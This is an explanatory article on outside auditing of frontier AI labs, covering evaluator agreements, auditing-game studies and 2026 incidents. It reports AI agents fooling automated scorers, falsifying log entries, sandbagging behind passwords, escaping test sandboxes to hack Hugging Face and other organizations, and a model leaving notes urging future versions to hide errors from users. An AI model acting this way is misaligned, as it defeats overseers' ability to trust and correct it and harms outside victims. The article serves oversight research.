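OpenAI's agreements of November 16 give Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce separate tasks. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run and will look especially for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the monitors during a three-week pilot over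 the summer, and that METR and OpenAI have since agreed in principle on another assessment of them.

Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests of trained models are good enough. It also plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). The 2027 study could be the most useful part of the program for readers of system cards, who can rarely tell what result would have stopped a release.

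Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behavior. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi writes that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

Apollo's agreement is the one whose terms are best known. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. The team will test four claims:

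1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can work against OpenAI without leaving suspicious reasoning behind, a clean record of internal use doesn't prove much. The fourth claim may also be the hardest to support, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

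Apollo has promised two public reports, one on training incentives and another on the remaining three subjects. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. But Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI, and OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

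The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can speak only to authorized employees whom OpenAI selects, and it must send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitor had failed for a week. Before publishing this, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

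This protects readers from rumors and honest mistakes. But employees may speak less freely if they know their employer chose them for the conversation and may have to approve what they say.

### How the terms compare

The table sets METR's arrangement at Anthropic beside Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | Agreed models, periods and records; OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
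| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Only authorized employees whom OpenAI selects |
| Choice of questions | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
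| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can publicly question a redaction | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Pay | METR takes no payment from frontier developers | Apollo generally charges clients market rates |

METR's terms are better for finding problems that no one thought to ask about. METR's staff at Anthropic can come across an incident in an internal discussion and follow it up. Apollo's task is narrower, but readers will know in advance which four claims it set out to test, so they will notice if one is missing from the reports.

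By November 23, METR had listed no report from its new arrangement at Anthropic. It had published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, on misalignment and automated research, but presented both as external reviews like the earlier ones. Apollo's reports will probably take longer. The start date was still unknown when OpenAI announced the agreement, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Even a team that started on the day of the announcement would not complete its four months until mid-March 2027.

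### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Zvi welcomes the November agreements and calls the four evaluators good choices, but he argues that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. He also points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its obligations under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

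ITPro reports that OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and plans further embedded work. For now, Zvi is right about the gap, since Apollo's researchers have to go through a company representative to ask an employee a question, while a member of an internal safety team can usually ask a colleague directly.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks this comparison works against the company. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures that regulators have developed over decades. Krell argues that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents and would miss things.

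Six people will surely miss things, but they can still do valuable work. A small METR team with much less access found the mistake about training in 2025 and the flaws in the employee survey in 2026. Krell's argument is strongest against anyone who treats a favorable report from such a team as proof that the company has no serious problems. The bank comparison is also flawed because a bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators to invite.

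### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang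 warned that people still at OpenAI would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They denied that the decision was related to safety concerns and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising such concerns. The company also repeated its commitment to embedded assessors and agreed with the letter on the need to preserve people's ability to monitor models.

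Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information it says the researchers mishandled. A company has to be able to punish leaks, and it would be unwise to give outsiders access without rules on what staff may share. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He expects the dismissals to discourage open discussion even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

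Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed its agreement with METR about six weeks later. The firings' effect on employees is harder to see from outside. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that all developers let evaluators interview staff in private. An OpenAI employee who knows why Korbak says he lost his job may want that privacy before answering an evaluator candidly.

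## Experiments on what tests and auditors can detect

When an evaluator such as METR or Apollo finds nothing alarming, readers can't tell whether the model has no serious flaws or the evaluator missed them. Researchers can study this by planting a flaw and counting how often auditors find it. They can also change one condition of a test, such as the tools a model has, and see whether its score changes. In these experiments, auditors missed many flaws even when they knew one might be there, and scores depended heavily on the test conditions.

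### Auditing games

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a blue team that doesn't know the flaw tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an early game run by Anthropic. The red team trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it, even by means its users wouldn't want, and to conceal this objective. Three of four blue teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

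Auditors did much worse in a later game, run by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team trained these two to imitate a weaker model so that their mistakes looked natural. It also gave models that did not sandbag odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion.

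The blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the team caught the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

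For tests of dangerous abilities, the training result may matter more than the score. A company that wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs the model's best performance, and it can get that without proving that the model was holding back. An outside evaluator can do the same only with permission to train the model, which black-box access doesn't include. The game had one blue team and few models, so it can't show how often auditors in general would succeed.

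### Automated auditors

Human auditors can be tested on a given flawed model only once, because afterwards they know its flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 flawed models and an AI agent to audit them. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

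The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the flawed model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. One tool meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

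The teams with deeper access won the 2025 game, but they could also search the training data. The tools in *AuditBench* covered only the model itself, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Together, they suggest that auditors should ask for training records as well as weights.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3% of the flaws in models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and were trained less strongly to conceal it. It found 22.2% in models that had learned from example conversations and were trained more strongly to conceal it. In the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

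A newer method trains a small add-on that makes a model report behaviors it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59% success rate for it on the same set of models, against 53% for the next-best method. The lead is uncertain because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool. Even the leading methods miss about two in five flaws, although the auditing agent knows that every model has one.

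AI can also help human auditors. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make a model fail, with and without an assistant that suggested scenarios. The average share of their attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the assistant. However, 35 of the 71 found no failures with or without the assistant, so the number of people a company reports as having attacked its model is weak evidence of how strong the attack was.

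### Finding sabotage in research records

An auditor who reviews a company's safety case has to judge the research behind it as well as the model. Redwood Research tested how well people can do this in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026). An experienced researcher played the part of a misaligned AI, carrying out ten new safety experiments honestly and then producing 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a false conclusion. In one, the researcher skipped a technique that would have made the experiment work and reported that the effect didn't exist.

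Twenty-five auditors with varying experience carried out 104 audits. For each, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full code and activity logs, two AI-written audits, and unlimited computing power to rerun experiments. They also knew that half the projects were sabotaged. Their suspicions were barely better than guesses, with an AUROC of 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77). AUROC is the chance that an auditor's suspicion of a random sabotaged project exceeds that of a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

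The auditors fully identified a given act of sabotage only 17% of the time. For 16 of the 33 acts, no auditor made even a partial identification. Frontier models working alone probably did better, although they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the acts, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.74 and fully identified 26%. The study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the models' leads over the auditors.

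False alarms are a bigger obstacle in practice. At one suspicion threshold, the human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. If only 10 of 1,000 real projects were sabotaged, the auditors would flag about 5 of those and 307 of the 990 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged, so a company would soon stop investigating the flags.

Combining the best answers from all three to six human audits of each project raised the score from an average of 22% for a single audit to 47%, with partial answers counted as half. That supports using several independent teams, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for its highest assurance level, but someone would still have to identify which answers were right.

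### What planted flaws can't show

These games are good for comparing methods, because every auditor faces the same flaw and the researchers know what it is. They can also show that a method is easy to fool. They don't measure what share of real flaws an audit would catch, and it isn't clear whether real flaws would be easier or harder to find.

Some planted flaws are probably too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerges from ordinary training might be spread more widely. Others may be too hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed the same behavior on its own might reveal it in its chain of thought. *Would this change your answer?*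 (2026), a study of tools for explaining models' behavior, also says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones.

Some models built to test auditors don't reliably show the flaw planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found no flaw in one of the other six may have been partly right.

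The games also leave out much of a real audit. METR spent almost ten weeks on its first review of Anthropic's evidence and questioned the company about it, while Redwood's auditors had 90 minutes and no one to ask. But players know that someone has planted flaws, while real auditors don't know whether there are flaws to find or what they would look like.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can undermine a test by recognizing that it is being tested, even if no one has planted a flaw. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, increasingly affects tests for deception. Researchers measure it in several ways, each of which detects something different.

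The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes tests is to look for statements such as "this looks like a test" in its chain of thought. This gives a minimum estimate, because a model may recognize a test without writing so. Another method is to ask the model directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same AUROC scale, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues treat this as a maximum estimate, since a model that can tell when asked may not think about it unprompted. Using the wrong questions for a model could lower its score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

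Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested. They can also vary the test, for instance by changing the consequences of a high score, and see whether the model's reasoning or behavior changes.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya on where this awareness comes from. They examined part of the training of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, before safety training began, when the company was rewarding it for solving hard problems. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The model seems to have picked up a general habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, which helps to earn rewards in many settings.

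Figures for newer models are often higher, but they come from different methods and tests, so the rows below don't form a trend.

| Model | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 during training | Statements in the reasoning, across alignment tests | 2%, rising to 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning, when high scores could block the model's release | 52%, against 0% in comparison versions |
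| GPT-5.6 Sol | Statements in the reasoning, in Apollo's tests | 16%, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 |
| Six OpenAI models | Statements in the reasoning, in a safety test and in similar real coding work | 57.0% to 83.7% in the test, 4.6% to 23.5% in real work |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice, in Anthropic's automated audits | 43%, against 32% for Opus 5 |

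### Why a clean result means less

If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the result doesn't show how it behaves when it sees no sign of one. A fall in stated awareness may not be an improvement. In one test in OpenAI's study, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of the training run and o3's release, its misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and its reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down bad ones.

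The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's lower figure, which Forkast reported. In August 2026, Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who they appear to be talking to, and answer AI company employees more cautiously. Its leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but that this is no longer visible in newer models.

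*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it measures the cue's effect on behavior directly.

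*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't measure this effect. The 43% figure shows how often awareness seemed to influence a choice, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

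Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, seemingly because they often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they inferred the right purpose, but in only 22.8% when they assumed the test was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, but the study suggests that bad results, like good ones, can be misleading.

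Evaluation awareness has already stopped some outside evaluators from reaching a conclusion. Ivanov points out in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo cited this awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so evaluators would benefit from using records of real use to check whether their artificial tests are believable.

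### How effort changes a score

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a weak harness can hide an ability completely. A model that can save its progress and retry failed steps may finish a long task that it would never finish in a simpler setup. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in memory.

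Test results also depend on how much computing the evaluator allows. When AISI raised the limit in its simulated cyberattack tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, without changing the model, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. If an evaluator had stopped at 10 million tokens and reported that the model fell below a threshold, that result would have reflected the token limit as much as the model's ability. OpenAI recommends treating such a score as a lower bound and reporting the expected cost of each success.

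Cheating can inflate a score, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers stopped counting successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring.

The right amount of effort depends on the claim. To find out what a model can do at its best, an evaluator should use the strongest setup a capable user might build. To compare two models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, the evaluator should use a setup that matches the attacker's. AISI's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and built a harness that reused it automatically, so a test with single prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was.

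OpenAI now advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. This should lead to fewer scores that are too low. Outside evaluators still need time to build their own harnesses, and they also need to design some of their own tests.

### A laboratory check on written tests

Companies often judge biological risk from written questions, on which leading models outscore experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial to find out whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while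 the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. No one received instruction in the laboratory methods.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong.

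AI may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizable effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it fits the finding that people with AI help usually got further before they failed.

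The trial is strong evidence that a high score on a written test doesn't translate directly into success in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the current danger, because it tested novices using models from mid-2025. Models have since become better at laboratory questions, and people with more training might have made better use of even the older ones. Repeating the trial for each new model would be hard. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended, by which time all three companies had released newer models.

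## What the incidents of 2026 showed about earlier checks

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organizations. Outsiders can compare these incidents with earlier system cards and test results. Evaluators had already found that models cheat on tests and break rules to finish a task. But no published check covered the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and several other incidents began with faults in the test environments.

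### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In mid-May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some had reached the internet without permission by May 26, and an internal team noticed around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using a message board, but the responders on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

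A second alert followed on July 5, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made some fixes and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize how significant it was that the agents were communicating.

The agents set up a new message board the next day and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. A day later, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert, OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were involved, and it announced this on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

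Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its monitoring raised alerts two weeks before the break-in, so the bigger failure was how staff interpreted them.

### What earlier checks had found

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. OpenAI publishes system cards for models it releases, so this one had no public card, and there was no upcoming launch to prompt outside tests.

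The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders had tested. METR had found so much cheating that its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs. In its May report on four companies, METR had also found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to an automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

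OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), on work with Apollo Research, had already reported that models from several developers sometimes withheld or distorted information in controlled tests. Extra training cut the rate of this behavior in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but rare serious failures remained. OpenAI wrote then that models in use had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could cause significant harm, but that statement was about its products. Ten months later, agents with reduced safeguards worked for days on hacking tasks in its research environment, where they had far more opportunity.

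Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. But the incident surprised one of the outside investigators, who called it "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

Earlier tests provided much less evidence about what large numbers of agents might do together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several interacting agents. The card for GPT-6 Astra, published after the attack, includes a test in which Sol often followed improper instructions on a message board. A test like that before July would have been a more specific warning than a general finding that models cheat.

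### When the test environment fails

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organizations, according to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. A miscommunication had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case an internal model recognized that the target was real and stopped. In the other two the models continued, and one published a malicious software package that other people's machines downloaded 15 times.

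Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30. Two of the organizations it reached had not noticed anything until it told them, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Incidents like these later led Anthropic to raise its rating of alignment risk from very low to low.

OpenAI had a similar incident at Irregular. Irregular told a model that it had no internet access, although it did, and gave it a fictional target whose name matched a real web domain. The model treated the real site as part of the exercise and broke into it. Google's Gemini was involved in another case at Irregular. The firm later said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to one issue in a single test scenario. Companies that share an evaluator can therefore be affected by the same mistake, and several disclosures may represent only one independent failure.

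SC Media's commentary recommends that testing contracts require evaluators to tell customers if they later discover a faulty setup. To do that, evaluators must record which version and settings they used for each run. This modest requirement would also help readers of system cards, since a fault in the environment can invalidate a published score.

AISI, a government tester, had the same kind of problem. In July it carried out 122 runs in which its own test reached real systems, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that the incidents at AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. AISI's runs revealed bad behavior, as an outside test should, but they exposed other people's systems to it.

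Some incidents happened outside security tests. On July 20, OpenAI reported that it had pulled back another unreleased model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how the model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, found a way onto the internet and posted the results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

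### How long the public waited

ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that came to light after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian incident involved the country's Medicare portal and happened in June, but the public learned of it only in September.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use a message board in training | From mid-May | August 5 | About 12 weeks |
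| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Claude models break into three organizations | From April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest tests |
| Incident at the Medicare portal | June | September | 2 to 4 months |

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack quickly because the victim noticed and announced it. When victims notice nothing, disclosure depends on the developer, which may not know either. Anthropic didn't know about its three cases until it went looking. The delays in the table therefore include both time when a company didn't know about an incident and time when it knew but didn't disclose it. At least some of OpenAI's staff had known about the message board since May.

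### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions agreed in advance. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyze the data.

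The investigators originally planned to visit for two days and review about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.

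They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks they couldn't solve as intended, so they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models weren't knowingly hacking and may not even have considered their actions cheating. METR's transcripts contradict this, because agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway.

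OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26. METR had not seen it and did not check its claims. The two accounts differ in scope and on some facts.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July, and the response afterwards | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all evidence from July 7 onward |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
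| Agents' attempts to alter their records | None that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests |
| Impossible tasks | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) | The test's creators estimate 30% to 40% |
| OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned fixes | Covered | Outside the agreed questions |

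The two reports' disagreement about altered records matters most, because monitors and auditors both rely on those records. Neither report resolves the disagreement, and OpenAI's statement could still be correct if its monitors read a different log from the one METR received. But METR thought an AI grader checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR had.

The difference in scope also favors OpenAI. The investigators couldn't examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the planned fixes would work. They also didn't assess how the company handled the alerts. OpenAI called the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, but no outsider had the evidence to check this. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

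METR's report describes its own weaknesses at length. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

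Even so, the public learned things from METR that it wouldn't have learned from OpenAI alone, including the falsified entries. By early October METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Could tests of the final model have caught it?

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks come from models in internal use, that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models may recognize when they are being tested.

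Apollo Research had made a related argument on July 5, six days before the break-in. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine versions of a model saved at different points in training, the training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model might reveal a dangerous goal halfway through training and later learn to hide it, so that the final version shows no sign of it. Apollo said it was very uncertain about this but considered it likely.

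OpenAI's findings support Apollo on the timing. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had increased as training went on, and that improper data sharing by agents had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behavior because it produced correct answers. An outsider who read those records in June could have seen the problem coming, whereas a test tied to a public release would never have taken place. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions another example that surfaced in training, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

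The incident gives much less support to the idea that tests of the final version would have found nothing wrong. The main model openly displayed its tendencies during an evaluation, and OpenAI says the models were highly explicit in their reasoning about deceiving the grader. METR found heavy cheating in Sol with ordinary tests, and AISI's pre-release test of Astra found that it attacked targets no one had assigned. An outside evaluator with access to the internal model, a hard enough task and a secure environment might well have caught the behavior without seeing any training data.

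Apollo's July argument was also about models with stable, ambitious goals of their own, whereas the agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test. METR found signs that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, but none that they were trying to fool human reviewers. The case for giving outsiders earlier access is therefore strong, but it rests more on which models they get to see and when than on evidence that models conceal their goals by the end of training. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, because it planned to offer such assessments and has since agreed to do similar work inside OpenAI.

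Earlier access wouldn't have been enough by itself. OpenAI's own staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue. At Irregular, the fault was in the test environment, so an evaluator who studied only the model or its training would have missed it.

### What the incidents can't measure

These cases are few, and most became public because a company chose to disclose them. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, far more often than its public accounts describe. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, so a developer that has never searched may have cases it doesn't know about.

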